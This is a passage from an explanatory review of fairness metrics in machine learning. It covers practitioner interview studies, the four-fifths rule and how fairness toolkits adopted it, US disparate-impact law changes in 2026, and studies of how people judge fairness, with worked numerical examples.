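Here x is the number of recommendations each provider receives and n is the number of providers. G is 0 if all providers receive the same number, and it approaches 1 if one of many providers receives every recommendation. Suppose a platform has four musicians, two women and two men, and makes 100 recommendations.

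| Arrangement | Woman 1 | Woman 2 | Man 1 | Man 2 | G | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Second | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 0.30 | 20% |
| Third | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 0.10 | 40% |

In the first arrangement, four pairs of musicians differ by 30. These differences add up to 240 when each pair is counted in both directions, and dividing by 2 × 16 × 25 gives a G of 0.30. The second arrangement has the same four numbers, so it has the same G, although women receive far fewer recommendations. If the platform moved from the first arrangement to the third, G would improve, but women's share of recommendations would fall from 50% to 40%.

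The expert who mentioned the Gini coefficient knew about this limit but chose the metric because of the missing data. The expert described the coefficient as giving some idea of inequalities that don't necessarily match demographic ones.

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 teams at ten major companies and surveyed 267. Many interviewees could get demographic information only for a whole region or organisation, if at all. For example, district policies and privacy law typically prevent companies that serve US schools from collecting it for individual pupils. Of the roughly 184 survey respondents asked about tools for checking fairness without individual demographics, 70% said such tools would be very or extremely useful.

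One team working on automated hiring had tried to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided against using the tool, partly because it was buggy. Mislabelling applicants can hide a real disparity. In the hiring example, the model selects 56% of group A and 38% of group B. If a tool mislabelled a fifth of each group, the 100 people it labelled A would include 80 from A and 20 from B, and their selection rate would be 0.8 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.38, or 52.4%. The rate for those labelled B would be 41.6%. The gap would shrink from 18 percentage points to about 11, assuming the tool's mistakes were unrelated to the model's decisions.

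Other teams have considered collecting data from their own colleagues. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They interviewed a manager from each team, and seven teams then spent two 90-minute workshops planning a disaggregated evaluation of their own product. Three teams discussed asking employees to volunteer their demographic details. Some participants recognized that this data would be flawed because it would cover people who type and talk like those who build the system.

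*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook approached fairness. It says that internet platforms may ask for age and gender but rarely collect or infer race, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. The team lacked the data to analyze fairness for some groups because of an unresolved conflict between privacy and fairness. For *Fairness Practices in Industry*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who build recommender systems at seven large technology companies. Seven of the 11 said they had no access to information such as race, gender and employment.

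Missing demographic data is therefore the best supported of the constraints, although the evidence is less independent than the number of studies suggests. Madaio also co-wrote *Pragmatic Fairness*, and two of the researchers on the 2022 study had worked on the 2019 one, so they may have asked about problems they already knew. Yan and colleagues published in 2025 but conducted their interviews in 2022. The obstacle is still easy to believe, since companies document their privacy rules and interviewees have little reason to invent them, and a course on fairness metrics would not remove it.

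### Home-made metrics

The 11 practitioners in the recommender study mostly built their own metrics. They started with biases they suspected from experience, wrote tests for them, and added more tests after the system went live and users or a fairness team reported problems. By the end of a project, they typically had more than five new metrics specific to that system. One participant said most of the metrics the team developed were "intuition-based".

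The 11 participants had little time for reducing bias. Nine spent about 5% of their working time on it, or two hours of a 40-hour week, and the other two spent up to 10%. Seven said more time would help but were neutral about investing it, and two thought they should spend much more. One participant said the harm from a former employer's platform was "not so 'bad'", so there was no incentive to spend half the team's time on it.

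Participants also objected that most published metrics are designed for a handful of groups. One participant had thousands to consider. With 1,000 groups there are 499,500 possible pairs to compare, and a summary such as Fairlearn's demographic parity difference would probably depend on two small groups with unreliable rates. Another participant said the data for most subgroups were too sparse to compare at all.

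One participant was less confident in this objection, suspecting that existing metrics didn't suit recommender systems but thinking that studying the proofs behind them might help, if there were time. Yan and colleagues didn't examine the metrics that participants built themselves, so the study doesn't show whether these suited the products better or were just quicker to write. Other developers in the company may not be able to tell either, since about half of the participants had trouble reusing metrics built by coworkers, mainly because the coworkers had left code and comments without explaining what the metrics were for.

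The practitioners found lawyers easier to work with than fairness specialists. When the legal team refused a request for data, it did so clearly and gave reasons. The fairness team's advice was harder to apply. It sometimes used unfamiliar terms or referred to an outdated version of the system, and most participants could choose whether to follow it. Engineers may therefore use a metric they already have instead of one that a specialist recommends.

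Holstein and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2019. Most of their interviewees' teams had no fairness metrics to track. Several teams had searched the research literature and often found nothing that fitted their product. Much of that literature dealt with decisions such as hiring, while teams working on web search or image captions worried about representational harm. Researchers also concentrated on correcting the model and took the training data as given, but of the 21% of survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more data.

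Every company in the later study, on recommender systems, had a fairness team, whereas many of the 2019 interviewees did fairness work on their own time and initiative. Fairness teams may have become more common between 2019 and 2022. The difference may also be due to the choice of companies, because the later study covered only very large ones.

### Metrics that managers can follow

An expert who managed data scientists told Smith and colleagues that executives can understand technical information but easily get lost in the details, so it is easier to get everyone to support a metric that is easy to explain. Another industry expert preferred group fairness because coworkers understood it best and it still captured many of the differences in users' experience.

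Simplicity also affects which group metric a company adopts. A developer can explain a difference in selection rates to a manager in one sentence, while equalised odds takes longer. A developer who understands both may present only the selection rates. Managers' preference for a simple comparison between groups can also conflict with the available data, because the comparison is impossible without group labels.

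Evaluators may not choose the metric themselves. One expert explained that the definition of fairness often comes from higher up, because countries have different laws on harm and on which groups count as under-represented. Another said that a product manager commonly decides what counts as success. In these cases, the metric a developer uses is not evidence of what the developer understands.

Teams also need management's support to pay for an evaluation. In the 2019 survey, only 21% of respondents said their team prioritized fairness a lot or a great deal, and 36% said their team didn't prioritize it at all. Several teams in the 2022 workshops said their managers wanted evidence of harm before funding an evaluation, but the teams needed the evaluation to produce that evidence. Smith's experts described similar pressures. One said that even colleagues who believe in fairness work have to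 fit it around the tasks that will get them promoted.

An earlier study shows how the need for support can combine with gaps in knowledge. Smith, Beattie and Cramer (2023), in *Scoping Fairness Objectives and Identifying Fairness Metrics for Recommender Systems*, interviewed 15 practitioners at the music-streaming company Spotify. Each chose a recommender system and a possible harm, then followed a decision tree to a set of suitable metrics. The tree asked them to choose:

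- whether to measure fairness to providers or to consumers
- whether to compare groups or individuals
- for groups of providers, whether to check one group against a target or several groups against each other
- whether to measure how often providers appear in recommendations or how high they rank

The last choice matters because the two kinds of metric can give different results. A list of ten songs with five by women passes a test of equal representation even if those five are ranked last, but a ranking metric would show the problem. Four participants called this the hardest decision, and three of them said they didn't understand some of the technical vocabulary.

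Four participants found it easy to choose between group and individual fairness, but all four picked the option the researchers judged less suitable. One chose individual fairness despite wanting to know whether the system stereotyped providers from different countries, which requires comparing groups. These participants seem to have been confident without understanding the distinction, although some may have read "individual" in its everyday sense.

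Another participant took the most familiar path through the tree and arrived at a metric based on "utility", or how useful the recommendations are. The business already used that term, which would make it easier to win a product manager's support. Smith and colleagues treat such a choice as a response to organisational pressure, but the participant also avoided having to learn about the less familiar options. An interviewer would need to ask whether the participant would have made the same choice if the manager's support were guaranteed.

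Many of the practitioners were unsure which metric to choose because several suited their problem equally well. They didn't want to decide alone, and suggested involving product managers, fairness experts and user researchers. One engineer called the choice between representation and ranking a product decision as well as a technical one. Another recalled that in a previous job, individual engineers had ended up making such decisions, although the product manager should have taken part. The person with authority over the metric may therefore not be the person who understands it.

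The Spotify study covers one company, and the researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews. But it comes closer to observation than most of the expert interviews, because participants had to work through a choice and explain it.

### Groups that matter to the business

A fairness evaluation also depends on which groups it compares. One of Smith's experts contrasted the groups used in academic papers, such as race or gender groups, with those a music service might use: large and small producers, different genres, or high-quality and low-quality songs. The music service's groups are easier to defend to management because they correspond to parts of the market. This example came from an academic, and the study doesn't establish how many companies use market groups in place of the academic ones.

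Market groups can overlap with protected ones. Smith and colleagues point out that a small producer may be small because of unequal access to money or marketing, and that a song may sound "low quality" because the musician couldn't afford better equipment. But a comparison by market group can miss a disparity between protected groups. Suppose large and small labels each have equal numbers of men and women, and men average 1,400 plays and women 600 at both kinds of label. Both kinds then average 1,000 plays, so comparing them shows no gap.

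Even teams that compare protected groups can't examine them all. One industry expert's team listed 12 or 15 characteristics but tested only the most promising ones, given its resources. The same expert said the company thought asking users about unreleased features was too risky for its public image. Another expert's team made test accounts, such as one for a nurse in Bangladesh, to get a sense of what the system recommended to people the team couldn't reach, though it knew this was no substitute for asking a real nurse.

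Participants in the 2022 workshops set priorities partly by how severe the possible harm was, though most could only guess at this. They also considered how easily they could get data or fix the problem, whether a failure might go viral, and which customers mattered most. One participant said the team could address British English quickly, but its speakers are unlikely to be the people a text-prediction system serves worst.

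Many companies also rank languages and countries in tiers by business opportunity. One manager described starting with English in North America and worried that speakers of a third-tier language might get a productivity feature two years later, which would widen the gap in opportunity between the two groups. A disaggregated evaluation that followed the same schedule would reach those speakers last. Metrics computed only on English-speaking users would not reveal the problem, however well the team understood the metrics.

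### Whose losses count

Fairness evaluators often need the cooperation of a team that wants to release its product quickly. One of Smith's experts had heard modelling teams say that they were interested but too busy, and that the evaluators should come back in three to six months. Even when an evaluation goes ahead, the company must decide how much to give up to act on the result.

Three of the industry experts described making a system as fair as possible without letting a business measure drop by more than a set amount. The invented figures below illustrate this for a social network that wants to reduce the difference in exposure between two groups of people who post.

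| Version | Engagement, compared with now | Gap in exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 100% | 12 points |
| B | 99.8% | 8 points |
| C | 99.1% | 3 points |

If the company allows engagement to fall by at most 0.5%, it chooses B. If it instead put a gap of no more than five points first, it would choose C and accept the loss of engagement. Both policies use the same fairness metric, and the people who compute it may understand it equally well in either case.

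In the study by Madaio and colleagues, a team that built a fraud detector had a sharper conflict. Auditors wanted a strict model, while the money-transfer companies that used it wanted fewer transactions flagged. The team brought both parties together, and one member said the team "gave in to the commercial point of view". Another said that the customer, meaning the transfer companies, defines the best metric. The people whose payments the model might wrongly flag took no part in the discussion.

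Bakalar and colleagues try to make such choices explicit. They separate fairness into three levels: the product's goals, the policies that turn those goals into rules, and the implementation of the rules. Decisions about whose interests should prevail belong to the first two levels. The team checks at the third level whether the system makes the intended trade-off for every group.

Their method begins with the relative cost of errors. Suppose that missing a cancer is c times as bad as treating a healthy patient. For a patient whose probability of cancer is p, treatment has an expected cost of 1 − p and no treatment has an expected cost of c × p. Treatment is therefore better when

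p > 1/(1 + c)

If c is 4, the doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above 20%. As long as the errors are equally harmful for both sexes, this threshold applies to men and women alike, even if their base rates differ.

In Bakalar and colleagues' example, this rule misses two of nine cancers among women and three of seven among men, so the false negative rates are 22% and 43%. To lower the men's rate, the doctor could treat the next group of 12 men, two of whom have cancer. This would avoid two missed cancers, a harm of 8 on the chosen scale, but add ten unnecessary treatments, a harm of 10. By the doctor's own valuation, the men would be worse off.

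The team applied similar reasoning to software that removes bullying posts. It rejected demographic parity because the metric would require removing the same share of posts from every group, however much each group bullied. It rejected equal error rates partly because equalising them would usually mean a more lenient threshold for the group that bullies more. Harmless posts can also distort the false positive rate. If a group writes 1,000 harmless posts and the system wrongly removes ten, the rate is 1%. If the group then adds 1,000 birthday greetings that the system leaves alone, the rate falls to 0.5%, although the same ten posts are still wrongly removed. Bullies could similarly lower their group's false negative rate by flooding the platform with abuse that the system easily catches.

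This team understood the standard metrics and disagreed with them. But Facebook's own staff wrote the paper, and its worked examples are hypothetical. It doesn't report how the chosen metric changed any decision at the company.

The method also leaves the company to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error, which is the most contested choice. In the fraud case, if a missed fraud counts four times as much as a false alarm, the system should flag any payment with a fraud risk above 20%. If the transfer companies persuade the team to count the two errors equally, the threshold rises to 50%. A system that applied either threshold equally to every group would pass the implementation check. For this reason, Madaio and colleagues doubt that a company can cleanly separate questions of value from questions of measurement. Business priorities influence who sets the relative weight of the errors and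 which groups and data the team uses in the check. Bakalar and colleagues agree that the two kinds of question are intertwined, but argue that separating them helps people see where they disagree.

### Whether an imperfect measure is better than none

Smith and colleagues defend satisficing by arguing that imperfect work is better than inaction. No evaluation can cover every way a system might be unfair, so a team that waits for the ideal metric will wait forever. A team can instead use a simple measure to start discussing a problem, and improve the measure later. One industry expert added that a company without revenue will close, ending its fairness work. The defence of pragmatic fairness relies on an idea similar to the economist Amartya Sen's argument that people can recognise an improvement in justice without agreeing on what perfect justice would be.

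The objection to letting company constraints shape the choice of metric is that business interests then define fairness. If the company chooses which groups to evaluate by their market value, lets its customers choose the metric, and accepts only changes that cost almost nothing, the evaluation will mostly find problems that the company was willing to fix anyway. People who bring in little money may never appear in the results. Madaio and colleagues warn that such priorities can compound existing inequalities despite practitioners' good intentions. They also doubt that guidance from company leaders would reflect the needs of marginalised groups.

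Smith and colleagues acknowledge that simplified metrics and mock accounts can make harm worse, and that a team that waits for complaints on social media acts only after someone has suffered. They argue, however, that a company may not allow anything better. This is persuasive when an evaluator has no other option, but interviews can't show how often that is the case.

The defence also depends on teams improving their first attempts, and none of these studies followed a metric for long enough to show whether they do. One discouraging sign comes from Madaio and colleagues, who encouraged the seven teams to continue choosing metrics and groups between two workshops held two to six weeks apart. None of the teams had discussed it by the second workshop. The teams were busy and had volunteered for a research exercise, so this doesn't prove they would have neglected a metric already in use.

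Whether a rough measure is better than none also depends on how the team uses it. The Gini coefficient could prompt a team to look more closely by revealing that a few musicians receive most of the recommendations. But a team that used it as a target would favour the third arrangement in the earlier example, in which women lose a fifth of their share. One of Smith's academic experts suggested asking, before adopting a metric, how someone could improve the number without advancing the original goal, or even while undermining it. This check needs no demographic data.

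## The four-fifths rule and the choice of threshold

After choosing a metric, a team must also decide how large a gap it will accept. Several well-known fairness toolkits suggest a threshold of 0.8 for the impact ratio. The number comes from US employment regulators, who used it to decide which employers to examine more closely. Some software now uses it to classify models as fair or unfair.

### What the regulators meant

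The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against discrimination at work, issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures with other federal agencies in 1978. The agencies said they would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally would not if it was above four-fifths (EEOC, 1978).

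Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, reprint an example that the agencies published the following year:

| Group | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1.00 |
| Black | 51% | 0.85 |
| Hispanic | 48% | 0.80 |
| American Indian | 45% | 0.75 |

Only the American Indian applicants' ratio indicates adverse impact. The Hispanic applicants' ratio is exactly 0.8, which is just enough.

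The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, or if a recruitment drive has made one group's applicants atypical.

The agencies also look first at the whole hiring process. Suppose the company in the hiring example interviews the 56 people its model selected from group A and the 38 from group B, then hires 19 from each. The model's impact ratio is 0.68, so a developer who ran a toolkit on its output alone would get a warning. The agencies would not usually examine the model separately, because the ratio for the whole process is 1.

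Watkins and Chen traced the rule to Californian guidance from 1972 and found no official reason for choosing 80%. According to one anecdotal account, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. Some of them would have preferred a statistical test, but the state's enforcement staff could not realistically run one. Federal regulators also had limited capacity. By 1978 the EEOC faced as many as 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to set priorities. The federal agencies wrote that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition".

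### The legal steps after the statistics

Under the disparate impact doctrine in US discrimination law, an employer can be liable for a practice that treats everyone alike on paper if the practice disproportionately harms one group and the employer can't justify it. In the usual process, as Watkins and Chen describe it, a low impact ratio is at most an early part of the case.

The person bringing the claim must first present statistical evidence of a disparity and link it to a particular practice. This requires a suitable comparison. If few women work as firefighters in Brooklyn, a court might compare their share with the population of Brooklyn or of New York City as a whole, and the choice could decide the case. The parties also have to choose a statistical test. In one San Francisco case, two experts applied different standard tests to the same dispute and disagreed about whether the disparity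 was significant. Courts give such tests more weight than the four-fifths rule. In the hiring example, a gap as large as 56 versus 38 selections out of 100 would occur by chance only 1% to 2% of the time.

The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity. To do so under the guidelines, the employer must validate the practice, for instance with data showing that people who score well in the selection procedure also do well in important parts of the job.

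A valid procedure may still be unacceptable if a less discriminatory alternative exists. Under the guidelines, an employer with two procedures of roughly equal validity should use the one with less adverse impact, and should look for such alternatives during the validation study. According to Watkins and Chen, a bank that finds a less discriminatory lending model while preparing its defence has to switch to it and then start the assessment again.

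These later steps can reverse the impression the ratio gives. The flawless hiring model has a ratio of 0.5, further below the threshold than the actual model's 0.68. The company could still easily defend that model if "qualified" meant able to do the job, but would struggle if it meant popular with past managers. The lottery has a perfect ratio of 1, even though it harms B's qualified applicants.

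### How a rule of thumb became a definition

The first of the three premises in Watkins and Chen's argument is that the four-fifths rule is not the legal test, since failing it doesn't establish a violation and passing it doesn't rule one out. The guidelines support this, as does a 2021 case in which a federal court refused to accept technical compliance with the rule as a defence. The rule also belongs to employment law, and the main US regulations on fair lending don't mention it when they deal with disparate impact.

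Their second premise is that software presents the rule as if it were the test. They trace this to a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues, which defined a dataset as having disparate impact if the ratio was 0.8 or less. The definition drops the exceptions and the later legal steps, and it applies to any yes-or-no decision, whether or not the decision concerns a job. It also changes the arithmetic in three ways:

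- **It flags a ratio of exactly 0.8.** The Hispanic applicants in the agencies' example would pass the original rule and fail the new one.
- **It compares only two groups.** Suppose the agencies' example had 500 Black, 400 Hispanic and 100 American Indian applicants. Combined into one group, they would have a selection rate of 49.2% and a ratio of 0.82, which would hide the 0.75 for American Indians.
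- **It divides by the majority group's rate instead of the highest rate.** If a model selects 40% of the majority, 60% of one minority and 35% of another, the second minority's ratio is 0.58 under the guidelines but 0.875 under the definition.

Watkins and Chen surveyed the documentation of seven toolkits and commercial products to see how far the threshold had spread. The download counts date from February 2022.

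| Product | Downloads | Name for the ratio or test | Suggests 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | 391,898 | Selection rate ratio | No |
| AIF360 | 178,736 | Disparate impact ratio | Yes |
| Aequitas | 83,750 | Impact parity | Yes, for other metrics too |
| Audit-AI | 21,159 | 4/5 test | Yes |
| Salesforce Einstein | Not available | Disparate impact | Yes |
| FairPlay Mortgage Fairness Monitor | Not available | Adverse impact ratio | Yes |
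| H2O.ai | Not available | Adverse impact ratio | Yes |

Audit-AI's developers called a ratio above 0.8 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". According to the Aequitas documentation, a group would "pass" on any metric, including the false positive rate, if its figure was between 80% and 125% of the reference group's. H2O.ai's authors were more careful in one paper, acknowledging that the threshold might not be relevant to other measures.

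The survey supports the second premise for six of the seven products. The exception, Fairlearn, suggests no threshold and accounts for 58% of the downloads in the table. Its users may still get a threshold from elsewhere. Watkins and Chen found an online tutorial whose author looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, didn't find one, and borrowed 80% from AIF360.

The third premise, that users will take a passing result as proof of legal compliance, has the least evidence. Watkins and Chen read documentation and did not interview users, and they acknowledge having no data on the toolkits' effects. Some practitioners in the hospital study took toolkits at face value, but they may not have thought that a good result showed legal compliance. A US employer who relied on a ratio above 0.8 in 2022 would also have been partly right, because federal agencies had said they would generally not treat such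 a ratio as evidence of adverse impact. The employer would have been wrong to expect the same from a court, and a mortgage lender would have had no such assurance from the agencies.

Watkins and Chen point out weaknesses in their account. Feldman and colleagues said they used 0.8 only for convenience of notation, and it is hard to show that the toolkits adopted 0.8 because of the Feldman paper.

A developer who treats the ratio as a target may improve it without addressing the cause of the gap. Several toolkits include a method that alters the data until the ratio is acceptable, whereas a legal remedy would start with finding out why the gap arose. If the cause is a test unrelated to the job, the employer can drop the test, but altering the data may improve the ratio and leave the test in place.

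### Ratios and differences

The ratio of two selection rates and the difference between them can give opposite impressions of the same model.

| Selection rates | Difference | Ratio of selection rates | Rejection rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 0.50 | 98% and 99% | 1.01 |
| 98% and 97% | 1 point | 0.99 | 2% and 3% | 1.50 |

In the first row, people in the second group are half as likely to be selected as people in the first. In the second row, the selection ratio is almost 1, but the model rejects people in the second group 1.5 times as often. Watkins and Chen note more generally that the ratio changes when one counts rejections instead of selections. In both rows, the selection rates differ by one percentage point, or one person in every hundred.

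The more useful calculation depends on the decision. If a model awards a rare scholarship, halving a group's chance is a serious disadvantage, and the ratio of selection rates shows it. If a model renews nearly everyone's disability benefit, the people at risk are the few who lose it, so the ratio of rejection rates is more informative. The difference between rates shows how many people the gap affects, which matters when planning a remedy.

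A fixed threshold for the ratio also permits very different gaps at different selection rates. The four-fifths rule allows a gap of up to a fifth of the highest rate, which is 0.4 percentage points if that rate is 2% and 19.6 points if it is 98%. At 98%, a model could reject 2% of one group and 21.6% of another, nearly 11 times the share, and still pass. A fixed limit on the difference permits very different ratios instead. With a limit of five points, a model that selected 4% of one group and nobody from the other would pass.

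The same problem affects the Aequitas threshold for error rates. Suppose a model wrongly selects 1% of the unqualified people in one group and 2% in another. The false positive rates differ by a factor of two, which is far outside the permitted range. The true negative rates for the same predictions are 99% and 98%, which is well within it.

### Whether a rough threshold helps with screening

The best defence of 0.8 is that regulators never needed it to be exact. An agency with tens of thousands of complaints has to decide which to examine first, and a simple calculation helps it find the largest disparities. A common threshold also prevents a company from looking at its results and then choosing a tolerance that its model meets.

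But as a screening test, the four-fifths rule often gives the wrong result when groups are small. Suppose a model gives everyone a 50% chance of selection, and a company tests it on 20 people from each of two groups. In about 46% of such tests, one group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's by luck. If the model instead gives the second group only a 35% chance, the true ratio is 0.7, which fails the rule, but the second group's observed rate will still reach four-fifths of the first group's in about 37% of tests. With 1,000 people in each group, each kind of error occurs less than 1% of the time.

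When groups are large, a model can pass the four-fifths rule even though chance can't plausibly explain the gap in selection rates. If a model selects 50% of 10,000 people in one group and 42% of 10,000 in another, the ratio is 0.84 and the model passes, although it selects 800 fewer people from the second group. A significance test would detect this gap, but with a million people in each group it would also detect a difference between 50% and 49.8%, which few people would consider important. The guidelines' exceptions address this by considering both statistical and practical significance, but toolkit versions of the rule usually omit this.

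Ferrara proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a hypothesis test that uses a standard large-sample method for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones. The test also gives the smallest disparity it could detect in a group of a given size, so a developer can distinguish a finding of no disparity from a case where the sample was too small to detect one.

A rough threshold is therefore easier to justify for a regulator than for a developer. It saves a regulator who screens thousands of employers a great deal of work, and the regulator can investigate further before acting on a warning. A developer has one model and can run a significance test with little extra effort. The habit of stopping at a pass is older than the toolkits, since the original rule let enforcement staff skip statistical tests when an employer passed, according to the account Watkins and Chen cite. The rule allowed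 this because statistical expertise and computing were scarce, but most machine-learning teams have enough of both.

### The law in late 2026

The US government has since turned against the guidelines. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 rejected disparate-impact liability to the extent that it creates a nearly "insurmountable presumption" of discrimination from unequal outcomes. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact was unconstitutional, and that unequal results should create liability only when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

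The opinion also changes the later steps of a case. By the Justice Department's summary, an employer would only have to show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. The person suing would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative with more equal results. The department argues that the guidelines pushed employers into racial discrimination, presumably because employers can equalise selection rates by hiring by race.

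The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It is not a court ruling and doesn't change any statute. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that private claims and claims under state law remain possible. The National Women's Law Center (2026) argues that the opinion contradicts decades of court decisions and Title VII, the employment section of the 1964 Civil Rights Act.

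Agencies have nevertheless begun to act on the Justice Department's opinion. The federal personnel office, OPM, issued an interim rule removing the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review. A search in early December 2026 found no final rule. But 15 days after the opinion, the government renewed its approval of record-keeping under the guidelines until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026).

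For a US developer, the chance of a federal investigation over a low impact ratio has therefore fallen, while the risk of a private lawsuit remains. The law firm Reed Smith, in *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact*, expects that some employers will be tempted to cut back on four-fifths calculations and validation studies. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, considers disparate-impact law one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, she argues that the essential question is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. Burrows and the Justice Department disagree about when unequal outcomes should matter legally, though they could agree on every ratio a toolkit computes.

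New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent bias audit no more than a year old and to publish a summary of it. The city's 2023 rules require auditors to report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The rules set no minimum ratio, so an auditor can complete the audit even if a tool's ratio is 0.5.

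The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software for screening job applicants as high-risk. Its rules for such systems will require developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take suitable measures against them. The Act does not prescribe a fairness metric or a threshold such as 0.8, so developers will have to choose and justify their own.

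## Whether the metrics match what developers and affected people call fair

A developer may understand a metric and still reject it as unfair. Researchers look for such disagreement by showing people models, decisions or metrics and asking which they consider fair.

### Three filters for toxic comments

In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023), Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues asked 24 people with AI experience to choose a filter for toxic comments on a new social media platform. Half of them had some work experience or education in AI fairness. The researchers trained a standard filter for accuracy alone. They trained an individual filter to classify a comment the same way when its identity word changed, say from "American" to "gay", and a group filter to be accurate on comments about each of six sets of identities.

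Participants chose a filter four times, each time after seeing a new kind of evidence.

| What participants had just seen | Standard | Individual | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy on comments that mention certain groups | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Four sentences with the identity word changed | 7 | 16 | 1 |
| Ten further checks of either kind | 9 | 11 | 4 |

The swing between the group filter and the individual filter is surprising because the two performed almost identically on the full data. The next table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a filter's accuracy on toxic comments and its accuracy on harmless ones.

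| | Standard | Individual | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 89.6% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Comments whose verdict survives a change of identity word | 49.7% | 73.6% | 72.3% |
| Average gap between accuracy on minority groups and overall | 6.0 points | 4.5 points | 4.6 points |

Participants favoured the group filter by 12 to 2 after seeing group figures, and the individual filter by 16 to 1 after seeing four single sentences. Those sentences made the individual filter look better than it was. One participant noticed that it "predicts everything as nontoxic", and those who chose it said that the identity words made no difference to its predictions. Across the whole dataset, however, changing the identity word changed its prediction for about a quarter of comments.

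Verdicts on single sentences may have carried so much weight because they are easy to understand. One participant said that "toxic" or "non-toxic" was easier to understand than a number, since it is hard to say what number is good enough. But participants ranked the ready-made group figures first among the ways of exploring the filters. Everyone also saw the evidence in the same order, so the study can't separate the influence of the single sentences from the effect of seeing them later.

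Some of the participants' choices seem to reflect real disagreement. All ten who kept the standard filter after seeing the group figures cited its success at catching toxic comments about minorities. On comments containing words such as "black" or "african american", it caught 94.2% of the toxic ones but passed only 59.5% of the harmless ones, wrongly flagging about four in ten. Ashktorab and colleagues conclude that the accuracy figures didn't make the problem clear enough. That may be right, but people can understand the figures and still disagree about which mistake is worse. One participant wrote that "we would rather overpredict toxicity than underpredict", while another thought it better to miss toxic posts than to flag harmless ones.

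The seven who chose the standard filter after seeing the sentences thought that identity words should affect the verdict, contrary to the idea behind the individual filter. One test sentence was "real americans? you mean [white, gay, latino] men, right?", and it is reasonable to think that its meaning changes with the word in brackets.

### Computing students on deserved outcomes

In *I agree with the decision, but they didn't deserve this*, Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues (2021) surveyed 99 students in computing-related fields. The students read about a car insurer's prices, an airline that moves passengers off an overbooked flight, and a lender that divides money between two applicants. They rated six statements about each decision, including one on whether they agreed with it and one on whether the person deserved the outcome.

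In the insurance case, 37% of students agreed with the decision and 49% denied that the driver deserved it. The paper presents this as people agreeing with a decision while finding it undeserved, but the two groups could be entirely different students. Students who agreed more strongly with the decision also tended to rate it as more deserved (r = 0.80). The statistical test shows only that students tended to give lower ratings for whether the driver deserved the decision than for whether they agreed with it. The paper also finds that appropriate factors don't make a process fair, but the 42% who approved of the insurer's factors and the 47% who called its process unfair could also be entirely different students.

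The lending case gives clearer evidence. The two applicants differed only in race and repayment rate, which was 70% for one and, by implication, 40% for the other. The lender had $50,000 to divide between them. If the repayment rate is the share of the money repaid, the three divisions compare as follows.

| Division | Applicant with 70% rate | Applicant with 40% rate | Expected repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
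| Equal | $25,000 | $25,000 | $27,500 |
| Proportional to repayment rate | $31,818 | $18,181 | $29,545 |
| Everything to the better payer | $50,000 | $0 | $35,000 |

Students judged the proportional division the most just and the last one, which returns the most money, the least. Group metrics such as equalised odds can't express this preference because they are defined for yes-or-no decisions about each applicant. But students may have rated the proportional division higher partly because it was better explained. It was the only case that stated a repayment rate, and 44% of students thought it gave them enough information, compared with 28% for the equal division and 21% for the one that returns the most money.

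Many students also objected to any use of sensitive attributes. Some argued that age and gender shouldn't affect the choice of which passenger to move, and some called using them illegal. Kleanthous, Kasinidou and colleagues (2022) likewise report in *Perception of fairness in algorithmic decisions* that sensitive attributes can be the most likely cause of perceived unfairness. Some of the practitioners who deleted sex from the tutoring data may have shared this objection. Students who reported earlier training in algorithmic fairness gave much the same answers as the rest, as one would expect if the objection is moral, though the survey didn't examine what the training had covered.

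### Inferring a metric from choices

People can have consistent views about fairness without knowing the name of any metric. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) used a series of choices to infer which metric matched people's views. They recruited crowd workers online, 100 for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each question showed the race, sex and true outcome of ten invented people, along with the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms, and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory.

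Suppose the ten are five men, three of whom will reoffend, and five women, one of whom will.

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men predicted to reoffend | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
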